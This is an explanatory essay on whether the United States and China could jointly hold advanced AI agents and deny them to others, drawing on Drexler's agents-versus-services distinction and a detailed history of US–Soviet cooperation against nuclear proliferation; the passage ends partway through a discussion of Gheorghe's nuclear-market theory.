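# Could rival great powers jointly hold advanced AI agents and deny them to others?

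## What would a great-power condominium over AI agents be?

A great-power condominium over AI agents would be an arrangement in which rival states, in practice the United States and China, hold the most advanced AI agents and jointly deny them to everyone else. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals over many steps with little human direction. No such condominium exists. The idea comes from the nuclear age, when the United States and the Soviet Union built huge arsenals against each other but still worked together to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

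The holders are the states that keep the agents. An outsider is any state, company or group that must go without them. Denial is anything the holders do to keep agents from outsiders, from export controls on chips to pressure on allies and, as a last resort, force. Breakout is one holder's attempt, secret or open, to gain a decisive lead over the other in breach of the bargain.

### Agents and services

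Withholding all AI from most of humanity would be very hard to defend, so anyone defending a condominium needs a line between what the holders keep and what everybody may have. The distinction between AI agents and AI services, developed by Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, could supply one. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler objected to the habit of picturing advanced AI as a mind with its own aims. Companies mostly develop AI to perform tasks, and Drexler thought that even superhuman AI could be an expanding set of services in which "agency is optional".

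A definition that Sotala (2020) posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, describes a service as delivering bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler's example is translation, which ends once the translated text is produced. A superb translation system might draw on more psychology, history, chemistry and engineering than any human translator knows, but training that rewards quality and efficiency would direct all of its computation to the text at hand. By contrast, an agent instructed to raise a company's market share over five years may know far less, but it has to choose its own intermediate steps, and money, access and influence help with almost any such goal.

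So the line depends on scope and has little to do with intelligence. Drexler even says that services can supply stable agents with narrow tasks.

The reason to withhold agents but not services is that an agent can carry out a harmful plan for someone who lacks the skill to do it alone, and it may also pursue a goal its owner never intended. Services can do harm too (Drexler lists their use by bad actors among the risks), but a human still has to combine the steps. Outsiders would also seem to lose little if Drexler is right that general-purpose agents offer no compelling value over a full range of services. An outsider might fairly reply that in that case the holders could give up their agents too.

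Drexler drew the distinction to think about safety. Using it to justify a policy of denial is a further step, and parts of Drexler's analysis complicate that step. People with access to a comprehensive range of AI services could use them to build agents unless someone imposed limits. If the powers holding the agents left services open, outsiders would therefore have many of the tools they need to build their own, although Drexler adds that the same services could help defenders contain dangerous agents.

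A worse problem is that a bargain restricting only agents would still allow each holder to pursue the lead it fears in the other. Drexler expects the fastest progress to come from automating AI research, which many specialised services could do with no agent in charge, and he grants that a lead there could open a large gap between first and second place. That gap might amount to a decisive advantage, meaning a lead so large that the other holder can no longer punish the leader or catch up.

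Language models have since blurred the boundary between services and agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler judged that his abstract model still fitted reality quite well, even though the technology was far from anything he had anticipated. The same trained model can now provide a service by answering a single question, or run for hours as an agent once a programmer gives it tools and a goal. A rule against agents would therefore have to govern how people use models as well as who owns them.

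### From shared territory to shared supremacy

In international law, a condominium is a territory over which two or more states exercise sovereignty jointly, without dividing it into national zones. Condominiums have been rare because they need steady cooperation and tend to become untenable when it fails. France and Spain have shared Pheasant Island, in a border river, since 1659, and each administers it for half the year. Joint sovereignty can also be nominal, as in Sudan, which Britain and Egypt formally shared from 1899 to 1956 while Britain took all the political decisions.

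The most encouraging case is Cyprus. From 688, the Byzantine emperor and the Umayyad caliph divided the island's tax revenue equally, and the arrangement lasted about three hundred years, even though the two sides fought almost constantly on the mainland. But tax revenue is easy to divide, and neither side could expect its half to decide the wider war, whereas advanced AI agents might decide a war.

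Scholars of international relations extended the word "condominium" from territory to world affairs. In *The Anarchical Society* (1977), Hedley Bull listed six ways great powers can keep international order. They can preserve the general balance of power, control crises and limit wars among themselves. Towards everyone else, they can exercise local preponderance, divide the world into spheres of influence, or form "a great power concert or condominium". Bull wrote, in a passage quoted by E-International Relations, that great powers "exploit their preponderance in relation to the rest of the international society", in concert or alone. Wilson points out in a review of the book that Bull was describing what great powers could do for order, not what they actually do or should do.

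"Concert" is the milder term in Bull's phrase. It means a habit of consultation among several powers, while "condominium" suggests joint rule by very few. The word recalls nineteenth-century Europe. *Coral Bell and the Concert of Power* reports that Bull's circle in London found it striking that the continent's great powers fought no war for mastery in the century after 1815.

Outside universities, the idea of a condominium served mainly as an accusation against the United States and the Soviet Union. France and China, which became nuclear powers in 1960 and 1964 respectively, made the accusation most forcefully. In August 1963, after the two superpowers and Britain agreed to ban most nuclear tests, China accused the superpowers of collusion. An American spokesman, quoted in the news report *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge*, called the ban "international co-operation for peace and not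 collusion against anyone".

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries would forgo nuclear weapons, revived the charge. In a headline, Peking Review (1968) called the treaty a "nuclear fraud" that the two superpowers had jointly hatched. French diplomats were more polite but no less hostile. In the French Foreign Ministry's *The Question of the Non-proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968), they described a joint effort to consolidate the world balance under the "dual control" of the superpowers, and objected that it would "legalize discrimination between States".

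In their notes on the *Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War*, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed in June 1973, American officials listed avoiding any impression of a US–Soviet condominium among their objectives. China still denounced the plan as an attempt at "U.S.-Soviet nuclear hegemony". The State Department's *Editorial Note* records the reply of Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, that if Washington had wanted hegemony with Moscow, it would not have needed an agreement, and that it had "many offers" without one.

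In November, after the Middle East war, the French foreign minister Michel Jobert told the National Assembly that an "effective condominium" of the two superpowers had left the international community powerless. *Telegram 30644 From the Embassy in France to the Department of State* attributes the speech to French ambitions to lead Europe. Those ambitions explain only part of it. Phil Williams describes a wider West European fear that the superpowers would settle matters at their allies' expense, and French diplomats had made much the same complaint in 1968 in a confidential note to their own embassies, where they had no outside audience to impress.

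Resentment did not always lead to defiance. France refused to sign the treaty but promised the United Nations that it would behave exactly like the states that did, as the French Foreign Ministry's *The treaty on the non-proliferation of nuclear weapons* (1968) records. The promise required little of France, which already had the bomb. Outsiders to an AI condominium would have no agents of their own, and they would be giving up a means of invention as well as a weapon. China, whose leaders once protested against two or three "nuclear overlords" (quoted by Camilleri in *ABC News Commentary*), would this time be a member of the controlling group.

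### Three forms

A condominium over AI agents could take three forms, which differ in how much each holder can see of what the other is doing.

Under mutual tolerance, the United States and China each run a national programme and do not sabotage the other's. Each polices its own companies, puts pressure on friendly states, and monitors the other with its own spies and satellites. In Bull's terms, this is closer to a concert than to joint rule.

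Under mutual inspection, each power would keep its own national programme and have the right to inspect the other's. In *America First Meets Safety First* (2025), Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and Grace Werner argue for a US–China deal on AI safety. They expect that each side would need to verify the other's commitments, probably by tracking the use of computing power. They point to the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Their deal falls well short of a condominium because it would put guardrails on both countries' systems without denying such systems to others, but a condominium could use the same verification methods.

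In a single shared project, the two governments would build and run the agents together and close their separate efforts. There are already proposals for joint AI laboratories. A shared project is the only form that matches the legal meaning of condominium, which is joint ownership of something undivided.

Closer ties can make a bargain less safe. Inspectors may learn things that help their own side's programme, and a partner in a shared laboratory may copy the work and leave.

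### Three tests of stability

A condominium is stable if it passes three tests, and it could pass two of them and still collapse.

A condominium must ensure that neither holder can gain by breakout, which means secretly exceeding the agreed limits. For example, one holder might fill an undeclared data centre with agents that do AI research while its declared programme respects every limit. If the other holder found the site fourteen months later, the hidden agents could already be several generations ahead, and threats of punishment might no longer deter the cheat.

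The holders must also keep others from getting agents, and they could lose their monopoly even if they honor their agreement with each other. A rich middle-sized state could accept the holders' open services without protest. Its engineers could then combine services such as coding and system design into an agent that neither holder sold them, along the route that Drexler described.

The arrangement also has to survive a crisis between the holders over some other matter. If China blockaded Taiwan, Washington might freeze Chinese assets, Beijing might send the American inspectors home, and the two governments might stop sharing their lists of suspicious chip buyers, even though nobody had cheated on AI and no outsider had an agent. The condominium over Cyprus survived such crises for three centuries, longer than most treaties between enemies last.

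Failing one test can lead to failing another. A holder that fears breakout may start giving agents to its allies, and denial then fails because of rivalry between the holders, even if outsiders have done nothing to get around it.

### The case for and the case against

The best argument for a condominium is that two powers can agree more easily than 190. Every additional party has its own secrets and demands, and might cheat. Even the French diplomats' hostile account of the nuclear talks shows how much two governments can get done this way. Washington and Moscow settled the core definition in private and then refused to change its terms, whatever their allies said.

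The two halves of the bargain, joint control and denial to others, also support each other. Stanley Hoffmann, in *De Gaulle, Europe, Atlantic Alliance*, saw an invitation to "duopoly" in American discussion after the 1963 test ban, on the reasoning that arms control is possible only if the two superpowers keep other states from rising. There is logic in this, though outsiders may call it greed, because neither holder will accept limits on itself if a third state can then overtake both. Brundage and Werner give another reason to consider two holders rather than one. They expect China to acquire very powerful AI whatever the United States does about chips, so an American monopoly is not a realistic option. They also warn that each advance by the leading pair makes it easier for others to replicate their systems.

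However, the two states best able to enforce a condominium, the United States and China, are also each other's main threat. Drexler is fairly hopeful that a well-prepared world could contain dangerous agents, but that hope depends on defenders having far more resources and being able to prepare unopposed. Together, the two states might have these advantages over outsiders, but neither has them over the other.

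The capabilities that make a holder a good policeman (wide surveillance, cyber weapons, vast computing power and the agents themselves) are also the ones its rival has most reason to fear. Brundage and Werner write that if Chinese leaders came to see American AI as a threat to the Communist Party's rule, they might cut corners on safety, bring forward plans to invade Taiwan or go after choke points in the chip supply. No third party could hold the two powers to their bargain, because the arrangement exists to keep anyone else from becoming strong enough to do so.

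## How did the United States and the Soviet Union cooperate against nuclear proliferation?

The superpower "condominium" that French and Chinese officials complained about was real in at least one field, preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Between the early 1960s and the end of the Cold War, American and Soviet diplomats drafted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, helped write rules for nuclear exports, and in 1977 worked to prevent a South African nuclear test. They cooperated while their governments backed opposite sides in Vietnam and southern Africa. The two governments never jointly used force against China's nuclear programme, although officials on each side raised the idea with the other.

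### The bargain over West Germany

When the United States and the Soviet Union began to discuss a nonproliferation treaty in 1962, they were worried about different countries. As late as February 1964, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, told Secretary of State Dean Rusk that Moscow worried most about Germany, and Rusk replied that the main American concern was China. Timothy McDonnell's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) uses declassified American records to show how the two governments agreed on a text less than three years later.

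The obstacle was nuclear sharing. Since the mid-1950s the United States had kept nuclear weapons on the territory of its NATO allies. American forces nominally controlled them, but allied forces were to use them if the Soviet Union invaded. By the early 1960s Washington was also promoting the Multilateral Force, a more ambitious plan for a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries. Its supporters in the State Department hoped that a share in the fleet would make West Germany less likely to want its own bomb, and that running the fleet together would help unite Europe.

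Soviet leaders took the opposite view. Their country had fought Germany twice in living memory, and they thought a fleet with German sailors would bring West Germany closer to the bomb. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, first demanded that both German states be free of nuclear weapons. That would have ended American nuclear sharing with West Germany as well as the plan for the fleet.

Two events in October 1964 made the question urgent. On the 14th, the Soviet leadership removed Nikita Khrushchev, and his successors soon declared that a NATO nuclear force was incompatible with any treaty. On the 16th, China tested its first bomb. President Johnson then appointed a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defence, to consider whether stopping the spread of nuclear weapons was still realistic or even desirable, and how to do it. In January 1965 the committee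 unanimously decided that it was worth the sacrifices involved. It recommended strong pressure on countries including West Germany, Japan, India and Israel, and advised Johnson not to wait until NATO had settled the future of its proposed nuclear fleet.

Between late July and September 1965, Washington and Moscow proposed rival draft treaties, and neither would accept the other's. On 29 October, Dobrynin told Rusk that the plans for a NATO force were the main obstacle, but that serious negotiations could start at once if Washington really wanted to prevent the "further spread" of nuclear weapons. McDonnell reads the word "further" as a hint that the American weapons already in West Germany might be allowed to stay. Rusk heard no change of substance, and American analysts were still puzzling over the remark days later.

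The Americans, meanwhile, needed something else to offer the Germans. Defence Secretary Robert McNamara's answer was the Nuclear Planning Group, a committee in which NATO defence ministers could discuss how the alliance would use nuclear weapons. It gave the allies a say without giving them new hardware. Gromyko at first objected even to that, complaining that it would give Germans access to nuclear weapons on a "political plane". By June 1966, however, Dobrynin was telling William Foster, the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, that Moscow was concerned about the fleet, not about the American weapons then in Germany or closer consultation among the allies.

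In May, Foster had already suggested a compromise text that "neither expressly permits nor prohibits" a NATO force. In September Walt Rostow, who had been one of the strongest supporters of the proposed fleet, advised Johnson to find out whether the Soviets would sign if the United States guaranteed never to give up its veto over firing the weapons. Later that month the West German chancellor, Ludwig Erhard, visited Washington and did not press for the fleet.

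Gromyko told Rusk over dinner on 10 October 1966 that the Soviet Union wanted nuclear states barred from transferring warheads to non-nuclear states, to alliances that mixed nuclear and non-nuclear members, or to alliances of non-nuclear states alone. He also made clear that Moscow would pursue the treaty despite the Vietnam War. Rusk drafted language to meet these terms, the Soviets sent back a slightly altered version, and by the end of November the two governments had a text that became Article I of the treaty almost word for word.

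The Americans gave up a fleet that Johnson had privately stopped supporting almost two years before, and in exchange the Soviets dropped their objection to American bombs on German soil. Neither side had to dismantle anything. West Germany lost the most from the deal and could not stop it. McDonnell writes that the superpowers gave their allies "a respectful hearing but not a veto".

The bargain also depended on Soviet silence about how the United States interpreted the treaty. In April 1967 American officials showed their Soviet counterparts the answers they were giving to nervous allies. Under the American interpretation, the treaty would cover warheads and bombs but not the missiles or aircraft that carried them. The United States also held that stationing its weapons in Europe would not count as a transfer, because the allies would receive control of them only if war broke out, when the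 treaty would no longer apply. The Soviets neither endorsed nor challenged this interpretation.

### The treaty's two tiers

Under Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that have nuclear weapons undertake not to transfer nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever", directly or indirectly. They also undertake not to assist, encourage or induce any non-nuclear state to make or acquire such weapons or devices. Under Article II, states without nuclear weapons undertake not to receive them or control over them, not to make or otherwise acquire them, and not to seek or accept help in making them.

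These phrases reflect much of the German dispute. "Any recipient whatsoever" covers alliances as well as states, as Gromyko had demanded, and "control" rules out a fleet whose European members could fire without American consent. "Other nuclear explosive devices" bars a government from building a bomb and calling it a tool for digging canals. Article I bans a nuclear state from helping a non-nuclear state build weapons, but it does not ban helping another nuclear state, and the United States went on helping Britain.

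Article IX of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified. Countries that developed nuclear weapons later could not gain that status under the definition.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept international inspection of all their nuclear material in peaceful use. The nuclear-weapon states had no duty to accept such inspections. In return for the others' restraint, they promised under Article VI to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament, but the treaty set no deadline and no penalty for failure. Article IV recognises every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits parties to help others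 develop it if they can. Any party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

Inspection was the last big dispute between the drafters. When the superpowers presented identical drafts in August 1967, they left Article III, on inspections, blank. The Soviets wanted inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body. America's West European allies preferred their own inspectorate, Euratom, which the Soviets saw as West Germany and its friends inspecting West Germany. The drafters settled the dispute by letting countries make agreements with the IAEA individually or as a group, so that Euratom could keep working under IAEA supervision. William Potter and Sarah Bidgood, historians of this cooperation, write in War on the Rocks' *The Good Old Days of the Cold War* that the Soviet negotiator Roland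 Timerbaev and his American counterpart George Bunn agreed on the scope of IAEA inspections while hiking around Lake Geneva.

Sixty-two states signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 1 July 1968, and it came into force in March 1970. West Germany signed in 1969 and ratified in 1975, which gave the Soviet Union the promise it had wanted most, that West Germany would not acquire nuclear weapons. The treaty recognised five nuclear powers, but France and China did not join until 1992, so for its first two decades only the other three were bound by the promise not to spread the weapons.

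### A cartel of suppliers

On 18 May 1974 India, which had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, exploded what its government called a peaceful nuclear device. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and the United States had provided heavy water for it. With ordinary nuclear trade and time, India had been able to build the device without another country giving it a weapon.

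The obvious response was for exporters to agree on stricter terms of sale, because otherwise a buyer refused by one could go to another. Companies in France and West Germany were then offering developing countries the two most dangerous kinds of plant, those that enrich uranium and those that extract plutonium from used fuel (reprocessing). Henry Kissinger, by now secretary of state, feared that the United States would look like "everyone's maiden aunt" if it alone demanded restraint. His staff advised him to get Soviet support first. His deputy, Robert Ingersoll, had noticed that Soviet policy was no looser than American policy in any area of nuclear exports.

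The Soviets had their own reasons for caution, having helped China in the 1950s with nuclear technology that it then used to build weapons. Sarah Bidgood, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California, compares what Moscow learned from this with the shock that India's nuclear test caused in Washington.

In 1975 seven nuclear exporters began meeting secretly in London: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. By 1977 the group had fifteen members, including the Soviet allies Poland, Czechoslovakia and East Germany. It became known as the London Club and later as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It was a supplier cartel, an agreement among states that sell a technology about what they will not sell and what conditions they will place on the rest. Unlike a commercial cartel, it was not meant to raise prices.

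Its guidelines, which the IAEA published in early 1978, set conditions for exporting a "trigger list" of reactors, nuclear materials and specialised equipment. Before a supplier could export any item on the list, the buyer's government had to accept IAEA inspection of it, guard it against theft and formally promise not to use it for any nuclear explosive. The buyer could pass the item on to a third country only if that country gave the same assurances, and for the most sensitive items the buyer also needed the original supplier's consent.

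The rules were tougher for enrichment and reprocessing plants, which can produce the material for a bomb. Suppliers agreed to "exercise restraint" in selling them and to encourage multinational plants in place of national ones. The buyer of an enrichment plant had to agree to get the supplier's permission before enriching uranium beyond 20 per cent, far below the level preferred for weapons. If the buyer copied the technology in a second plant, the conditions would apply to that plant too.

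None of this was legally binding or amounted to a ban. The guidelines also left out the condition that would have mattered most, that suppliers sell only to countries that accepted inspection of all their nuclear facilities and materials. Under the 1978 rules, a government could buy a reactor, open it to inspectors and still run another plant, secret or not, without inspection. The Soviet Union favoured the condition, but France and West Germany refused because they had contracts to protect. The group did not adopt it until 1992.

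According to Bidgood, the Soviet delegation at these meetings generally supported strict rules and sided with Washington more often than France, West Germany or Japan did. These American allies were harder to work with on this issue than the Soviet Union was because they had more to sell.

### South Africa, 1977

In early August 1977 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Jimmy Carter that the Soviet Union had detected a nuclear test site in South Africa. Brezhnev asked the United States and other governments for "energetic efforts" to stop a new nuclear power from emerging, according to the National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa’s Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023). The Soviets also approached Britain, France and West Germany. The Telegraph's *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR* places the site at Vastrap, in the Kalahari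 Desert, where South African engineers had drilled two shafts 750 feet deep.

A Soviet satellite had photographed the area on 3 and 4 July. According to Potter and Bidgood, it probably passed over that part of the desert because of a tip from a Soviet spy in the South African Navy. Sharing the discovery put a valuable agent at risk, because American officials could have asked how Moscow knew where to look.

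American officials at first reacted with disbelief. On 8 August, Acting Secretary of State Warren Christopher told Carter in *South African Nuclear Development* (1977) that the United States had no evidence of a test site in the Kalahari or anywhere else. An American satellite had already photographed the site on 4 July, but Bidgood could not establish when analysts first looked at the pictures.

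Two days later the State Department drafted a reply to Brezhnev, now declassified as *Response to Soviet Message on South Africa* (1977). In it, the Americans agreed that the two countries, as permanent members of the UN Security Council and parties to the treaty, had a "special responsibility" to prevent new nuclear states. They asked for the site's coordinates, size and layout so that they could judge for themselves. They also complained that the Soviet news agency TASS had just published the allegation, whereas the United States had kept the sensitive cases it raised with Moscow out of the press.

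The United States verified the Soviet report in less than a week. By 14 August, according to the State Department's *South African Nuclear Test Issue* (1977), Washington was telling the French foreign minister that American intelligence had confirmed a facility with many of the features of an underground test site. A newspaper account of the time, *S.A. action eases East-West strain*, reported that Carter privately told Brezhnev the next day that American reconnaissance confirmed the Soviet report.

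From then on, Western countries did most of the work. The Soviet Union had no diplomatic relations with South Africa and little to threaten it with, while the message to Paris described France and the United States as South Africa's two most important suppliers of nuclear equipment and materials. The State Department's *South African Nuclear Issue* (1977), a cable to the embassy in Tokyo, shows that American officials consulted Britain, France, West Germany and Israel to coordinate their approach, then briefed Japan. They asked South Africa for assurances that it neither had nor intended to develop nuclear explosives, that the Kalahari facility was not a test site, and that it would not conduct a nuclear explosion of any kind.

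Secretary of State Cyrus Vance (1977) set out the evidence behind American suspicions in *Letter, US Secretary of State Vance to South African Foreign Minister Botha*. The US ambassador passed on Carter's warning that a detonation would have "most serious consequences" for US-South African relations. South Africa gave all three assurances within about two weeks of Brezhnev's letter. On 26 August, the South African Department of Foreign Affairs (1977) instructed its embassies to repeat them.

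The officials who had asked for the promises doubted them. *South African Nuclear Issue* (Nye, Harrop and Kreisberg, 1977), a memorandum prepared for Carter, warned that the Kalahari site was still probably a test site. If diplomacy stopped at these promises, it warned, the United States would be in a "dangerously vulnerable position", vouching alone for a country that could explode a nuclear device at very short notice. South Africa's joining the treaty would not have solved the problem quickly. Inspectors follow declared nuclear material, and South Africa had declared none at the Kalahari site. The treaty's normal 18-month delay before inspections began would also have given South Africa time to stockpile highly enriched uranium. Other governments might conclude that they too could dig test shafts and even assemble devices as long as they didn't explode one.

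On 22 August 1977, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, reported in *Information Items* (1977) that American intelligence officials thought South Africa intended to continue its weapons programme and eventually conduct a test, but saw no pressure on its leaders to hurry. Delay was therefore possible, and that was all Carter wanted. *Turns Out We Came Closer Than We Knew* (Pierce, 2023) quotes a note in which Carter wrote that the South Africans should be allowed to lie about what they had been planning if they had to: "Let them save face." Brzezinski rejected a demand to dismantle the site as "too much to ask".

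On 6 September Carter approved a further offer, which Brzezinski set out in *South Africa* (1977). If South Africa joined the treaty and opened its enrichment plant at Valindaba to inspectors, the United States would supply low-enriched fuel for two reactors that France was building there. The United States would continue to withhold weapons-grade uranium and watch the Kalahari site. In the same decision, Carter approved approaching Moscow, as well as Paris, London, Bonn, Ottawa and Tokyo. South Africa did not take the offer. In July 1978 a British minister told Parliament that Britain and others were still urging it to sign the treaty and accept inspection (Hansard, 1978).

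While Moscow cooperated with Washington, it also embarrassed it in Africa. TASS accused the United States, other NATO members and Israel of helping South Africa develop nuclear weapons. Soviet diplomats were much milder in person. After Gromyko addressed the UN General Assembly that September, an American ambassador described Gromyko's remarks on the subject as "careful and moderate".

South Africa did not carry out a test in the Kalahari that year. But it kept its enrichment plant, and in 1993 President F. W. de Klerk revealed that it had gone on to build six bombs before giving them up. The superpowers had stopped a test but not the programme behind it, partly because the Americans, who had the leverage, settled for promises that their own experts did not believe.

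### Inspectors and regular meetings

Crises like this were rare, and most of the cooperation was routine. Much of it took place at the IAEA, whose inspections, known as safeguards, work much like an audit. A government declares its nuclear material, and inspectors compare the records with what they can count and measure. Between visits they rely on seals and cameras. Under the standard agreement that member states worked out in 1970 and 1971, inspectors aim to discover quickly if a government has diverted enough material for a bomb. Safeguards cannot physically prevent diversion, but they are meant to give other governments time to react.

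Soviet officials had once regarded such inspections as a Western intrusion, but they came to accept them after 1963. By the 1970s the two delegations in Vienna usually worked together, as they did at the conferences held every five years to review the treaty. They cooperated often enough that other countries complained of "superpower collusion". Bidgood reports that for much of the Carter and Reagan presidencies senior officials from the two sides also met every six months to discuss the full range of proliferation problems, and that this cooperation continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979.

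Anatoly Torkunov was first secretary at the Soviet embassy in Washington in the 1980s. In a preface to Orlov and Semenov (2021), *Russia-U.S. Nuclear Nonproliferation Dialogue*, he writes that even then the two governments could deal with each other professionally where their interests met, including on preventing proliferation. A Soviet missile had brought down a South Korean airliner, Reagan had called the Soviet Union an evil empire, and fear of spies was so widespread that American acquaintances left their office doors open when Torkunov visited, so that their secretaries could see and hear everything. Talks on proliferation continued, though they did not always produce breakthroughs.

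In the late 1970s the two countries spent two years drafting a ban on radiological weapons, which would scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, but other countries never adopted their joint text. The United States had proposed the ban to head off a Soviet resolution against all new weapons of mass destruction, which one American thought could cover "virtually anything". The negotiators finished the text despite a dispute over American plans for a neutron bomb. Potter and Bidgood think the contacts were still useful because they made later talks on chemical weapons and nuclear testing easier.

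### China

In all these cases the superpowers used persuasion and commercial pressure, mostly against countries that depended on one of them for protection or technology. After China broke with Moscow, it depended on neither, and three times in the 1960s one superpower sounded out the other about harsher measures against it.

In July 1963 President Kennedy sounded out the Soviet Union about stopping China's nuclear programme. The diplomat Averell Harriman was in Moscow to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. In a cable of 15 July, since declassified, Kennedy told him to raise the Chinese programme privately with Khrushchev and find out whether the Soviet leader would act against it or accept American action. Kennedy argued that even a small Chinese nuclear force could be very dangerous to everyone. Khrushchev talked readily with Harriman about other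 nuclear matters, including peaceful explosions, but he played down the danger from China and would not discuss it further.

Khrushchev had good reasons not to help the Americans attack China. China was still formally a Soviet ally under a 1950 treaty, and a Chinese delegation was in Moscow that same month to discuss the quarrel between the two communist parties. The Chinese accused Khrushchev of selling out to the Americans, and joining an attack would have proved the charge to every other communist party. A Chinese bomb also seemed a greater threat to the United States and its Asian allies than to the Soviet Union, which would have suffered much of the political damage from stopping it.

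Johnson's advisers tried again the following year. On 15 September 1964 they decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack alone, but they were willing to explore joint action with the Soviets, possibly including preventive military action. Ten days later McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, raised the subject with Ambassador Dobrynin, who treated a Chinese bomb as more or less inevitable and said it would have only a psychological effect in Asia. China tested its first bomb three weeks later.

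It is doubtful that Soviet agreement would have led to an attack. A State Department study earlier in 1964 had concluded that a strike would probably delay China's programme by only a few years and that the political damage would be heavy. American intelligence also knew too little about the programme to be sure that a strike would hit the right plants. Analysts expected a plutonium bomb, but the device China exploded in October used enriched uranium.

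By 1969 the Soviet Union felt threatened by China. Chinese and Soviet troops had fought on their border in March and again in August, and China had a hydrogen bomb. On 18 August Boris Davydov, a second secretary at the Soviet embassy in Washington, asked a State Department official, William Stearman, over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. Davydov suggested that an attack would remove the nuclear threat for decades and might discredit Mao Zedong enough for opponents in the army and the party to take over. He also asked what the United States would do if China requested its help, according to Stearman's declassified record of the conversation.

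Davydov was asking the Americans only to stay out, and he may not have been speaking for anyone who could order an attack. His question may have been a genuine probe, or one of several threats that Moscow was letting slip that summer to frighten the Chinese into negotiations. Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, suspected that the Soviets wanted it to look as if Washington knew of their plans and would not mind. In a memorandum of 29 September, he urged Nixon to make clear that the United States was not playing along.

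According to Kissinger's memoirs, Nixon had already told the National Security Council on 14 August, four days before the lunch, that the United States could not allow China to be smashed in a war with the Soviet Union. A Soviet victory would have strengthened America's main rival and removed the one large communist state willing to oppose it. On 5 September the under secretary of state, Elliot Richardson, said publicly that Washington would be deeply concerned if the quarrel turned into a major war.

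The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, met Zhou Enlai at Beijing airport six days later, and border talks opened in October. In July 1971 Kissinger flew secretly to Beijing to begin repairing relations with China. The Americans had once hoped the Soviets would help them prevent China from getting the bomb.

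## Why did that cooperation hold, and how much did it achieve?

China and India both built the bomb despite the superpowers, but the many new nuclear states that officials feared after India's test never appeared. By 2014 ten countries had built nuclear weapons, and one of them, South Africa, had given them up. Scholars disagree about how much credit the superpowers deserve for the limited spread, and about why two enemies kept working together. Two theories by political scientists address both questions. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's theory starts with what governments want, while Eliza Gheorghe's starts with what they can buy.

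### Collusion

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) that the Non-Proliferation Treaty combined a cartel with a bargain, and that neither could have worked without the other. The nuclear powers acted as a cartel that imposed an unequal arrangement on everyone else. Under the bargain, other states willingly gave up the bomb in return for help with nuclear energy and a promise of disarmament. Most earlier accounts described the treaty as one or the other.

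They make the case with a mathematical model from game theory, in which each player's best choice depends on what the others do. Maddux and Macdonald (2017) describe the model in *Article Review Forum 68*, a collection of reviews by four specialists. The players are the two superpowers and all the other states. Most of the other states prefer a world with few nuclear powers, so they will go without the bomb as long as they expect their neighbours to do the same. A few want it whatever anyone else does. The superpowers have to decide whether coercing those few is worthwhile.

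A superpower that threatens to cut off an ally's reactor fuel or withdraw its troops may lose the ally, especially if the other superpower offers better terms. Each will therefore pressure its own allies only if it expects the other not to interfere. Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers colluded partly to share the burden of enforcement and partly so that neither could take advantage when the other pressured an ally. They prefer the word "collusion" to "cooperation" because the two governments reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and made other states bear the burden.

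Even two superpowers can coerce only a limited number of countries at once. Suppose the limit is five. If a hundred countries could build a bomb and four insist on it, the superpowers can stop all four, and the other ninety-six have no new nuclear neighbour to fear. If eight insist, three succeed. Their neighbours then want bombs too, so the superpowers face fifteen determined countries instead of eight, and they can no longer contain the spread. Coercion therefore works only while most countries comply willingly, and complying is safe for them only while coercion stops their neighbours from getting the bomb. If this is right, a system of denial could look solid for decades and then fail quickly.

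The model does not explain why the superpowers waited until the 1960s to cooperate. Coe and Vaynman argue that each had once hoped to gain by letting selected clients have the bomb, but lost that hope after seeing how nuclear allies behaved. France built its own weapons and defied Washington inside NATO, while China took Soviet nuclear help and then became Moscow's enemy.

They use archives on the treaty and a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join it or broke its terms. They find that, as the theory predicts, the superpowers pressed other countries to accept the treaty and responded to suspicious nuclear activity, and neither offered help or reassurance to governments seeking the bomb. They conclude that the regime substantially reduced proliferation, which earlier studies had not found.

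The data are better evidence that the superpowers colluded than that collusion worked. A superpower may keep out of a dispute because it has agreed to, or because it sees nothing to gain there. Success rates can also mislead. Kaplow (2015) finds that a country's pattern of treaty memberships affects whether other countries will commit substantial resources to enforcement against it, and argues that they use those memberships to judge whether pressure would change its behaviour. If governments mostly pressure countries that are likely to give way, a high success rate is a poor guide to how well pressure would work on a determined one.

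### The nuclear market

*Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), by Eliza Gheorghe of Bilkent University, examines how governments that have decided to build a bomb get the means to do so. Gheorghe argues that most of them look for suppliers. By her count, the nuclear trade helped eight of the ten nuclear states to some degree, all except the United States and Britain.

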